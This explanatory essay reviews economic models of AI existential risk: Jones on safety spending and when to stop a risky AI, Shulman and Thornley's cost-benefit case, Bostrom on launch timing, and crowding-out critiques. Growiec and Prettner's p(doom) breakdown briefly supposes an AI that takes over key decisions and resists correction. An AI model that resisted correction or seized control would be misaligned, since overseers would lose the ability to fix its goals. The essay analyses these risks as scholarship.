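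The hypothesis can matter even if it is unlikely, though. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 99% chance that it never falls. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 1.7 centuries, 17 times as much as if the danger were sure to continue. The value stays near fv only if we are much more than 99% confident that humanity will never become safe, and the history of a few dangerous technologies since 1945 can hardly justify that much confidence.

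## How much is it worth spending to protect people already alive?

US policy usually values a life at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls somewhere in the next twenty years, that is $5,000 per person a year, or nearly 6% of GDP. Jones (2025) uses this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* to argue that the world spends far too little on AI safety. He gives future generations no weight, so his argument hardly depends on the disputes over discounting and how many people will live in the future.

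Jones takes a 1% risk as a cautious benchmark, well below the median estimate of 5% among machine-learning researchers. Removing that 1% risk entirely is worth $100,000 a person, but the value of a programme depends on how much of the risk it removes. One that removes a tenth is worth $10,000 a person.

Jones also compares AI with Covid. Facing a mortality risk of about 0.3%, the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly because people stayed at home. If AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice may make sense. Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, and in an earlier paper he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow found that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. However, neither figure shows how many deaths the lost output prevented, and there is no such number for spending on AI risk either.

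Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York questions the parallel with Covid in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He notes that Covid killed identifiable people and the cost of fighting it was clear, while the danger from AI is more speculative and nobody has defined the investment. He suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on it, although its trends are more predictable than AI's.

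### How the model works

Jones imagines a population that faces a single moment of danger in T years' time. Until then it can spend a share s of GDP each year on safety and consume the rest. With income set at 1, it chooses s to maximise

u(1 − s) + (1 − P) × V.

Here u is the utility people get from consumption, P is the chance that the danger kills everyone, and V is the value of the rest of their lives if they survive. Jones sets the curvature of utility, γ, at 2.

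To find V, he divides $10 million by average consumption of $56,000, which makes the remaining life of a 40-year-old American worth about 180 years of consumption. In the baseline, the danger comes after ten years, when that person has 30 years left instead of 40. After a discount of 1% a year, the life at stake is worth about 120 years of consumption.

Spending lowers the risk according to

P = P₀ × [1 − φ + φ(1 − ξ)^(sT)].

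In the baseline, the risk if nobody spends anything (P₀) is 1%. The fraction of that risk that spending can remove (φ) is one half, and the share of the removable part that one full year's GDP would eliminate (ξ) is also one half. Spending a year's GDP over the decade therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP lowers it to 0.625%. No amount of spending lowers it below 0.5%. Jones has no data from which to estimate φ or ξ, so he assumes middling values and tries many others.

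In the baseline, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The table shows what happens when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 | 0.67% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2 | 1.20% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93% |
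| Money can remove 80% of the risk | 20.8 | 0.39% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 20% of the removable part | 7.2 | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable part | 12.5 | 0.57% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78% |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 | 0.62% |
| The danger comes in 5 years | 16.9 | 0.78% |
| The danger comes in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62% |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to the present population | 29.5 | 0.56% |

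Very effective spending calls for a smaller budget than the baseline, because less money does the job.

Jones then ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and exactly zero in 33%. The best share is zero when the risk is small or spending does little to reduce it. Dividing the baseline value of P₀, φ or ξ by five or more is enough to make it zero. When he allowed initial risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with no spending fell to 13%.

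To include future generations, Jones adds their welfare to V. He assumes that there are only as many future people as present ones, and values each future life at twice a 40-year-old's, since a 40-year-old has already lived about half of theirs. This triples V and raises the best share to 29.5%. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives are about a million times the present population. If they all count, the best share under the same formula is more than 95% of GDP.

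### Ten years of spending and one year of cost

The baseline result contradicts the simple calculation. Jones values eliminating all the removable risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but the baseline result is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, or 158% of one year's GDP, to eliminate only two-thirds of that risk. Each person gives up about $134,000 to lower their chance of dying by a third of a percentage point, a reduction worth $33,000 at $10 million a life.

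The March 2025 version of the paper undercounts costs. All ten years of spending reduce the risk, but the model sets only one year's lost consumption against the benefit. Counting all ten years has the same effect on the answer as dividing the risk by ten. Jones finds that the best spending is zero when the risk is 0.1%, and 8.3% of GDP a year when it is 0.5%. With the full cost included, those answers apply to risks of 1% and 5%. The averages from his simulations are too high for the same reason.

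A large budget could still be worthwhile at a risk of 1%. In slides from August 2025, Jones calls $100 billion a year, about a third of 1% of GDP, "straightforward to justify". Over ten years it would cost about $2,900 per American, a fair price for lowering the risk by 0.03 percentage points. His baseline formula implies that the money would lower it by only 0.011 points, but the formula treats the first billion dollars as hardly more useful than the hundredth. A field that has had little money probably has some excellent unfunded projects. If early spending lowers the risk about three times as much as the formula implies, $100 billion a year is worth spending.

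### The ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion with a much smaller budget and no growth model. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war together give a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. An American alive today would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

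They propose a package of measures that would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of it would go to pandemic preparedness, including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens. The rest would pay for nuclear arms control and for AI safety and governance. They assume that the package lowers the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

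1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 points, because such a catastrophe would kill at least five of the world's nine billion people.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves about 180,000 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If they are saved only at the end of the decade, and the discount rate is 7%, the present value is $646 billion.
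5. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive.

The package's benefits therefore exceed its cost on cautious assumptions. With their preferred figures (a 0.5-point reduction in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits to all Americans are more than 20 times the cost.

The 0.1-percentage-point reduction is Shulman and Thornley's judgment. They defend it by asking readers to picture every version of our world that fits the evidence, and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to imagine but gives no independent reason to believe it. On their cautious figures, the package fails a cost-benefit test if the true reduction is below about 0.08 points.

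They have better evidence for the pandemic measures. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than those measures cost. Nobody can do the same calculation for AI because there is no comparable record. But AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the package, and by the same cautious method, that spending pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.002 percentage points, or one in 50,000.

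Shulman and Thornley also describe the longtermist policy that they think voters would reject. A government that followed it might pay scientists in risky fields large salaries to do something else, or build sealed colonies far underground and train their residents to restart civilisation. It would raise taxes and cut Social Security, medical care and parks to pay for this. Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics, plus whatever citizens will contribute out of concern for the future. An average contribution of $5 a year from Americans would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they think would be enough for extensive refuges.

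They claim that this policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist one, since the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and later measures partly duplicate them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape leads to an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Halving either chance reduces the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, and then halving the other reduces it by only another 0.25.

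A strict longtermist would not be satisfied with "almost". By Bostrom's count of future lives, cutting extinction risk by a further 0.01 percentage points is worth a trillion lives. The proposal is a sensible political compromise, but longtermists have to give something up to accept it.

### Is extinction the sum of everyone's deaths?

The $10 million figure comes from small, separate risks, such as those people take in dangerous jobs. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly more in AI safety, but points out that his method depends on the further assumption that losing all human life is exactly as bad as the individual deaths added together. It might be worse, because extinction also destroys everything that people hope will outlast them, or less bad, because part of the harm of an ordinary death falls on the survivors and extinction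 would leave none.

Chevalier tests the assumption on asteroids, which could also kill everyone. NASA began serious work on deflecting them in 2015, and in 2022 it changed the path of a harmless one. She estimates that this work lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, at a generously estimated cost of $3 billion. For 340 million people, that is about 4,100 lives saved on average, or roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of Jones's comparable figure of $7.5 million. At that lower value of a life, optimal spending in his baseline model is zero.

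Her estimate is rough because it treats any asteroid that hits the United States and is big enough to destroy a city as if it would kill everyone in the country. Leaving out those asteroids raises the figure to about $1.2 million a life, which is still low.

But low spending doesn't prove that people care little about extinction. Chevalier cites a 2023 poll in which 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. She suggests that voters may find tiny probabilities hard to judge, so politicians feel little pressure to spend more. This problem is worse for AI because even experts disagree about the probability.

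Countries can also leave the work to others. People who stayed at home during Covid mainly protected themselves, but a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone. Few countries outside the United States and Europe pay for asteroid defense. Similarly, if the United States paid to make AI safe, other countries could benefit without contributing. Chevalier warns that if the United States slowed its own AI development instead, some countries might respond by taking more risks.

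Lashkari argues that a method based on deaths may understate the total danger of AI even if it prices extinction correctly, because some catastrophes would leave people alive but without work, or under the rule of whoever controlled the technology. The value of a statistical life can't be used to price those harms.

### What would the money buy?

Jones's simplest formula multiplies the risk, the value of a life, and the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones considers 0.01 a plausible minimum for that percentage. With a 1% risk and a life worth 180 years of consumption, it gives spending of about 1.8% of GDP. His full baseline uses 0.275, which is more than 27 times as large. Lashkari compares the two cases in his slides. At 0.01, the $100,000 that a person would pay to remove the risk supports spending of only $1,000, compared with about $14,000 in the baseline.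 The recommended spending therefore depends mainly on how much it reduces the risk, which nobody has measured.

Shulman and Thornley's guess is more optimistic than Jones's. They expect their $400 billion package to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. In Jones's baseline, the same amount would lower it by about 0.0045 percentage points, less than a twentieth as much. Shulman and Thornley spread the money over three dangers, which explains some of the gap, but no evidence shows which guess is closer to the truth.

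Extra spending could even increase the risk. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (an "oom", or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) asks how much a dollar reduces the risk, and observes that many people who work on AI risk accuse one another of making it worse. Jones excludes this possibility by assuming that extra spending always lowers the risk.

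It is also unclear whether the field could absorb this much money. Shulman and Thornley estimated that the world spent less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, so $100 billion a year would be more than a thousand times as much. Shulman and Thornley budgeted up to $10 billion for AI over a decade, but Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones, gives Jones's minimum as more than $310 billion a year. That would be about as much as all AI investment in the United States when Lashkari wrote, which he put at roughly 1% of GDP. Nobody can train enough safety researchers in a year or two to use that much money well. Some of it could go to computing power for experiments, but extra chips help only if researchers know which experiments to run.

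The budget could be spent on slowing AI down instead. In *i think we will be ok*, Gans says the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically, which he thinks won't happen because AI is too valuable. Lashkari makes a related objection to the model, which treats the pace of AI as fixed and safety as something people can buy separately. Most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how AI develops, so adopting them would mean losing benefits that AI would have brought. Jones's earlier model of growth and extinction risk covers that trade-off.

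Jones leaves the choice of policies open. He describes AI companies as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each keeps racing because slowing down alone would not stop the others. He suggests taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax might be useful even if the research achieved little, because it would make companies pay for some of the risk they impose on everyone else.

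Lashkari also questions whether a government should settle on one probability and maximise expected utility. It could instead choose the policy that does best under the worst probability it finds credible. This favours safety spending if the worst case is simply a higher risk, since a government unsure whether the risk is 0.1% or 5% would plan for 5%. But if the worst case is a high risk that money can't reduce, the same rule favours spending nothing.

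His point about learning is more useful. In Jones's model, people choose a single level of spending for the whole period, whereas a government could fund several approaches, see which work, and expand those. Early spending would also provide some of the missing evidence about effectiveness. But gathering good evidence could take longer than the danger allows.

### Several catastrophes at once

Other dangers besides AI might also justify large budgets, and the usual test of comparing each project's benefit with its cost can fail when the projects are large. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show this with a small example in *Averting Catastrophes*. Unless prevented, two catastrophes are certain to happen at a future date, and each will halve consumption. Preventing either one would require giving up 35% of consumption both now and at that date. People would be willing to give up to 40% to prevent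 one, so each project passes the test by itself.

They should still prevent only one. Martin and Pindyck ignore discounting and set γ at 2, so the utility of consumption c is −1/c. Consumption starts at 1.

| Choice | Consumption now | Consumption later | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5 |
| Prevent one | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

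Paying for the first project leaves people poorer, so they feel any further sacrifice more. Preventing one catastrophe would also leave them better off in the future than they would otherwise have been, so preventing the other matters less. They would now give up only a third of their remaining consumption to prevent it, which is less than the 35% it would cost.

Other dangers can also raise the value of preventing one. People would give up 33% to prevent a catastrophe if it were the only threat, but 40% if there were a second. The second catastrophe would make them poorer, so they would have greater need of whatever the first project saved. Dealing with the most serious danger first is not always best. Martin and Pindyck give a case with three catastrophes in which one project has by far the largest benefit relative to its cost, yet the best policy is to carry out only the other two.

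Part of the result changes because these catastrophes destroy income, while Jones's catastrophe kills people. Someone who may die in a nuclear war anyway has slightly less reason to pay for protection from AI, though Jones thinks the other risks are too small to matter much here. But the budget problem remains, because money for every kind of safety comes out of the same consumption. If AI, pandemics and nuclear war each justified spending 8% of GDP when considered alone, a country should not necessarily spend 24%. Shulman and Thornley's package largely avoids this problem, since $400 billion over a decade is about 0.13% of GDP a year.

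## How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

Jones's spending model takes the pace of AI as given, but in his earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), society chooses it. He imagines an AI that makes incomes grow by 10% a year while it runs but might also kill everyone, and asks how long people should let it run. He chose 10%, about five times the usual American growth rate, to be generous to AI, and he admits that he made up the yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%. A journal published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

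### When to switch the AI off

Let g be the growth rate while the AI runs and M the yearly risk of extinction. After T years, consumption per person has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−MT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount for ever. Society chooses T to maximise

e^(−MT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

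where u is the utility of a year's consumption and death counts as zero. The discount rate and the size of the population scale the whole expression up or down, so they don't affect the best T.

The answer depends on v(c) = u(c) ÷ (c × u′(c)), which is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI adds a fraction g to everyone's consumption and puts lives worth v(c) at risk with probability M. It is worth having as long as

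M × v(c) < g,

so society should switch the AI off once v(c) reaches g/M.

If a life with 40 years left is worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000, or about six times average American consumption of $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, the ratio of growth to risk, g/M, is 10, and society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. If the risk is 2%, g/M is only 5. A year of life is already worth more than five times consumption, so society should never switch the AI on.

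The time v(c) takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on γ, the curvature of utility. Richer people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose by dying, and a higher γ strengthens both effects. The table gives Jones's results for a 1% yearly risk.

| γ | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
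| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, society accepts a one-in-three chance of human extinction, but it would not run the AI at all if the yearly risk were 2%. With γ at 2, even much faster growth would justify little extra risk. An AI that brought 30% growth at a 1% yearly risk should run for about five years, for a total risk of about 5%.

### A single gamble on unlimited wealth

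A one-off gamble shows why γ matters so much. Suppose everyone either dies or enjoys a higher level of consumption for good. The most risk worth taking is then

1 − u(today) ÷ u(after winning).

If consumption, c, is 1 today and a year of life is worth six times that, then utility at γ = 2 is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. People should therefore refuse any risk above one in seven, or 14%, however much wealth they would gain. At γ = 3, utility is 6.5 − 1/(2c²), and the limit is about 8%. Logarithmic utility, 6 + ln c, has no upper bound, so it sets no such limit on risk.

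| Consumption rises | Most risk worth taking, γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| Tenfold | 28% | 13% | 8% |
| A hundredfold | 43% | 14% | 8% |
| Without limit | Anything short of certain death | 14% | 8% |

Jones finds the last result for γ = 1 unappealing and notes that much of economics uses higher values.

Even the limits of 14% and 8% are too generous, because people would get richer without AI. In Jones's second model, society can refuse the gamble and keep growing at 2% a year. The most risk worth taking for unlimited consumption is then

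1/(1 + 6(γ − 1)) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g/R),

where g is now ordinary growth of 2%, and R, also 2%, is pure time preference minus population growth. The left-hand fraction is the limit from the simple gamble, and the right-hand one reduces it to allow for what ordinary growth would bring anyway. The result is 7% at γ = 2 and 2.6% at γ = 3. If AI brings 10% growth instead of unlimited consumption, the limits are 4.9% and 1.9%.

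### Why longer lives raise the limit

An AI that speeds up science might also cure diseases. Suppose it cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100. With 10% growth, the highest extinction risk worth taking then rises from 4.9% to 29% at γ = 2, and from 1.9% to 26.5% at γ = 3.

Extra consumption adds little once utility is near its upper limit, but extra years of life keep adding value. In the model, halving the death rate makes the population grow half a percentage point faster, which lowers R from 2% to 1.5%. The future is then worth a third more, even if nobody gets richer, and a 25% risk of losing it exactly cancels that gain.

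Caring more about the future can raise or lower the limit on acceptable extinction risk. If AI only makes people rich, the limit falls to zero as R approaches zero, because humanity would be risking an endless future for wealth it could reach anyway. But if AI also halves the death rate, an R of 0.55% drops to 0.05%. The future then becomes eleven times as valuable, which makes a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction worth taking.

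That last result shouldn't persuade many longtermists. It assumes the birth rate stays the same, so that fewer deaths mean permanently faster population growth. Jones also gives a version in which a fixed number of people are born each year and live twice as long, and the limit there is 50%. In both versions, society must choose between risky AI now and no AI ever. But people who care about the distant future lose little by waiting a few decades for a safer system, since later generations would still get the longer lives.

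Jones acknowledges that delaying AI until its risk stops falling may be best, and says his limits would then apply to the remaining risk. Like his spending model, this model treats extinction as no worse than everyone's separate deaths, so anyone who thinks extinction is worse should accept less risk.

### A planner who nearly always refuses

Growiec and Prettner find far lower limits in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They first break the danger into four questions:

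1. Will transformative AI arrive? (p₁)
2. If it does, will it take over the most important decisions? (p₂)
3. If it takes over, will its goals conflict with human welfare from the start? (p₃)
4. If they don't, will it resist correction when its goals later turn out to be wrong? (p₄)

The chance of doom is then

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

The fourth question covers an AI that means well at first but still causes a disaster. For example, fast growth could have side effects that build up unnoticed, and an AI with fixed goals might not respond to them.

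The chance of doom alone isn't enough to judge whether the gamble is worth taking. Someone who answers 50% to every question gets a 19% chance of doom and a 6% chance of a lasting, well-run AI economy. Someone who is sure that AI will arrive, puts the chance of a takeover at 80% and answers 10% to each of the last two questions gets a similar chance of doom, 15%, but a 65% chance of such an economy.

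Growiec and Prettner then ask what a planner acting for all humanity would choose. They assume that growth can explode only if AI takes over, because people would otherwise hold it back. Their planner compares growth of 1.75% a year under human control with, say, 30% under AI. The comparison leaves out a case that their own scenarios allow, in which advanced AI raises growth somewhat while people stay in charge.

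The table gives their results for 30% growth and pure time preference of 3% a year. The middle column shows the highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction. The right-hand column shows how long humanity must survive for the growth to be worth it, assuming AI is certain to cause extinction eventually.

| γ | Highest acceptable immediate risk | Shortest acceptable time until certain extinction |
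|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

They prefer a γ of 1.5. At that value, the planner would also reject any AI whose yearly risk kept rising with the logarithm of consumption.

Even this cautious planner would accept certain extinction after two centuries, because the planner discounts the future. At a discount rate of 3% a year, everything after the 196th year carries only 0.28% of the total weight, which is also the immediate risk of extinction that the planner would accept. At 0.2% a year, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it were more than 3,500 years away.

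Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient population would accept a higher immediate risk of extinction, but their figures show this only when γ is 1 or less. Lowering the rate of time preference from 3% to 0.2% raises the highest acceptable risk from 45% to 88% at γ = 1, but cuts it from 0.28% to 0.08% at γ = 1.5. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so ordinary growth eventually brings people almost as much utility as explosive growth would, and a patient planner has little reason to risk extinction.

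The gap between Growiec and Prettner's 0.28% and Jones's limits comes mostly from how they value life. In Growiec and Prettner's model, life is worth nothing at bare subsistence consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that amount. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 times annual consumption, compared with six times in Jones's model. For an average American, that would be $17 million a year instead of $250,000. Using Jones's value and keeping everything else the same raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%. Growiec and Prettner test many growth and discount rates, but not this assumption, so their claim that AI must be "almost" completely safe is much less robust than it looks.

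### Can faster growth make humanity safer?

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell argue that growth can pay for safety. In Aschenbrenner's 2020 version of their model, as Growiec and Prettner present it,

yearly risk of extinction = k × C^ε ÷ H^β,

where C is consumption, H is the amount of safety people have bought, and k, ε and β are constants. More consumption raises the risk, but richer people value survival more and extra consumption less, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. The risk rises at first and later falls. A 2025 version has people choose what share of output to consume, and humanity can escape extinction only if that share falls towards zero fast enough.

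Faster growth makes each early year more dangerous, but it also brings forward the time when society is rich enough to buy a lot of safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that humanity may then face less risk overall because it spends fewer years in danger. Suppose the yearly risk depends only on how rich people are. An economy growing at 4% a year spends half as long at each level of income as one growing at 2%. If the slow economy has an 18% chance of extinction on the way to safety, the fast one has about a 9% chance.

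This argument works best for dangers that come with a certain level of wealth, such as existing weapons that any rich country can afford. It is weaker for AI, which might cause the danger as well as the growth. If each new generation of AI carries its own risk, building them faster doesn't reduce the total risk, and it increases that risk if more funding can't speed up safety research. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* itself suggests that, if transformative AI could come soon, prioritizing safer technologies for several years might be quite valuable.

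The model also assumes that someone will pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner warn that countries may fail to coordinate, or that an AI in charge may have locked in its goals before anyone noticed the danger.

### Waiting to learn

Jones reports that Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in their 2023 paper *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that the best policy can be to delay a technology with large benefits and large harms if some of the harms are irreversible. Delay lets society learn about the harms before it commits to the technology.

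For example, suppose a technology would permanently double everyone's consumption, but is equally likely to be harmless or to carry a 10% risk of extinction. At γ = 2, a doubling justifies a risk of about 8%, so a society that had to decide today should accept the average risk of 5%. But if research could show whether the technology was harmless, society should wait for the result and adopt it only if it was. With pure time preference at 3%, it would be worth waiting up to about 12 years for an answer.

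Aschenbrenner and Trammell treat slow progress as extra years in danger, while Acemoglu and Lensman treat it as time to learn. Which effect matters more depends on how much of today's risk would exist without advanced AI. Waiting is much more dangerous if humanity is already at great risk from other causes than if AI would be the main threat.

Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk*, adds a pause to Jones's first model. He first lets the economy grow at 2% a year whenever the AI is off. This matters most with Jones's 10% growth and 1% risk, where the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 if utility is nearly logarithmic, and to zero if γ is 2 or 3. If AI brings much faster growth, the effect is modest, because people who are already very rich gain little from another 2% a year.

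He then considers a six-month pause that permanently lowers the AI's yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause is worthwhile only if curvature is low and either people discount the future lightly or the pause cuts the risk to 0.9%. In most of his cases it does slightly more harm than good, because it delays growth of 30% a year. At best, it raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses are around 0.4%. Houlden also calculated the best length for a pause, but in 2025 he reported an error in the code for that calculation. With the error corrected, some pauses are worthwhile.

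These effects are small because of an assumption that pausing achieves little. The results in *The Economics of p(doom)* imply that a much longer pause could be justified if it worked. At γ = 1 and with 30% growth, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. By the same calculation, the planner would wait about eight years for AI if doing so eliminated that risk.

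### Bostrom's case for hurrying, then pausing

Nick Bostrom, whose count of future lives did so much for the longtermist argument, has since examined the question for people alive today. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares AI to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. People now have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing, and everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it therefore raises life expectancy as long as

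(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%.

This figure depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount their own future years at 3%, the limit becomes about 44%. If medicine adds only 20 years, the limit without discounting is 33%. Bostrom also tries models in which each extra year of life is worth less than the last, and the best waits in these models are somewhat longer.

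His main question is when to launch. Each year of waiting makes AI safer, but about 2.5% of the people who might have benefited die. Suppose the risk is 40% now and falls by a tenth of its level each year. Waiting another year lowers it by 4 percentage points, and the deaths that year offset only 1.5 points of that gain, so waiting is worthwhile. The gain and the loss become equal when the risk reaches 20%, after about seven years. If the risk fell by only 1% each year, waiting would not be worthwhile. If it halved every year, three or four years would be enough.

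Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest just after researchers get the finished system to study. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely. The release date should also depend on what safety tests find.

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause in AI development could backfire. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may refuse to pause again when it matters. It could drive work into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI capabilities might jump when it ended. Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, so his list is a reason to design a pause carefully but not much evidence against having one.

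In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says that his models do not by themselves imply any policy, and that he has left the question of future generations for later work. Someone who appears to be Bostrom also wrote in the LessWrong discussion of the paper that, all things considered, he would not endorse counting only existing people.

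Counting future people could make delay the better choice. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that even a very long delay can be right if it lowers existential risk. If humanity could last a billion years, a thousand-year delay would use up one millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in a million.

### Who takes the gamble?

All these models calculate the best choice for a whole population, but people within it would choose differently depending on their consumption and age. In Jones's model at γ = 2, someone who consumes half the average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own annual consumption, and would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%. Under Bostrom's assumptions and a 3% discount rate, a person with 10 years left should accept a risk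 of up to 76%, while a person with 60 years left should accept no more than 34%.

The poor would accept more risk only if they shared in the gains. If AI brought unlimited consumption to half the population and nothing to the rest, the highest extinction risk worth taking for the population as a whole would fall from 14% to 8% at γ = 2. The half who gained nothing would also face this risk, but would have no reason to accept any.

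In practice, a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will probably decide how much risk to accept. Growiec and Prettner suspect that such people are unusually willing to take existential risks. To allow for this roughly, they lower γ from 1.5 to 1, which raises the acceptable immediate risk from 0.28% to 45%.

Competition can push even cautious leaders to launch superintelligent AI. Suppose launching carries a 10% risk of extinction, and a company thinks there is a 90% chance that a rival will launch if it doesn't. By holding back, the company lowers the risk to humanity by only one percentage point and gives up all the profit. If every company reasons this way, they all launch and humanity faces the full 10% risk. States have the same problem, and Growiec and Prettner note that an agreement within the United States would fail if China did not cooperate.

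When AI developers will take more risk than humanity should, better safety research can increase the danger. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors would accept more, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the danger. Suppose a leader would launch an AI at any risk below 15%, while humanity as a whole should accept no more than 5%. At a risk of 20%, the leader doesn't launch. If a new technique cuts the risk to 10%, the leader launches, and humanity faces a 10% risk instead of none.

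## Does concern with future AI risk crowd out present problems?

In Jones's models, money for AI safety comes out of everyone's consumption, but a real government would have to take it from a particular budget, and critics fear that people who already need help would lose most. Wim Naudé worries that poor countries would lose aid, and Daron Acemoglu worries that present problems would lose political attention. Kaushik Basu of Cornell University doesn't dismiss the risk of extinction, but he is more concerned with the power that AI gives to a few very rich people.

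Many of the best-known objectors to the focus on future AI risk are not economists. *Big bang, low bar* reports that the editors of *Nature* urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". A House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported the same complaint from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*.

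Present harms are not evidence against future ones. Acemoglu ended an article about the harms of existing AI by telling readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Scott Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that nobody would accept this reasoning about climate change, since wildfires today don't make famine in 2100 less likely. Acemoglu's objection works only if the two concerns compete for something scarce.

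### Aid, safety research and data centres

In *Longtermism*, a December 2022 article for the South African news site Daily Maverick, Naudé argues that longtermists would want to divert money from development aid, though he doesn't name an aid programme that has lost money to AI safety. He quotes one longtermist as writing that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country. He wants to keep longtermists from shaping policy at the United Nations and the African Union.

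Spending on future AI risk has so far been small enough that it is unlikely to have diverted much money from present problems. Growiec cites an estimate that the world spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic AI risk in 2020. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to research on alignment, which tries to make AI pursue the goals people intend. There is no reliable current total that includes companies and governments. For comparison, rich countries gave roughly $210 billion in official aid in 2024, according to the OECD. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan to invest $725 billion in 2026, much of it in AI, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

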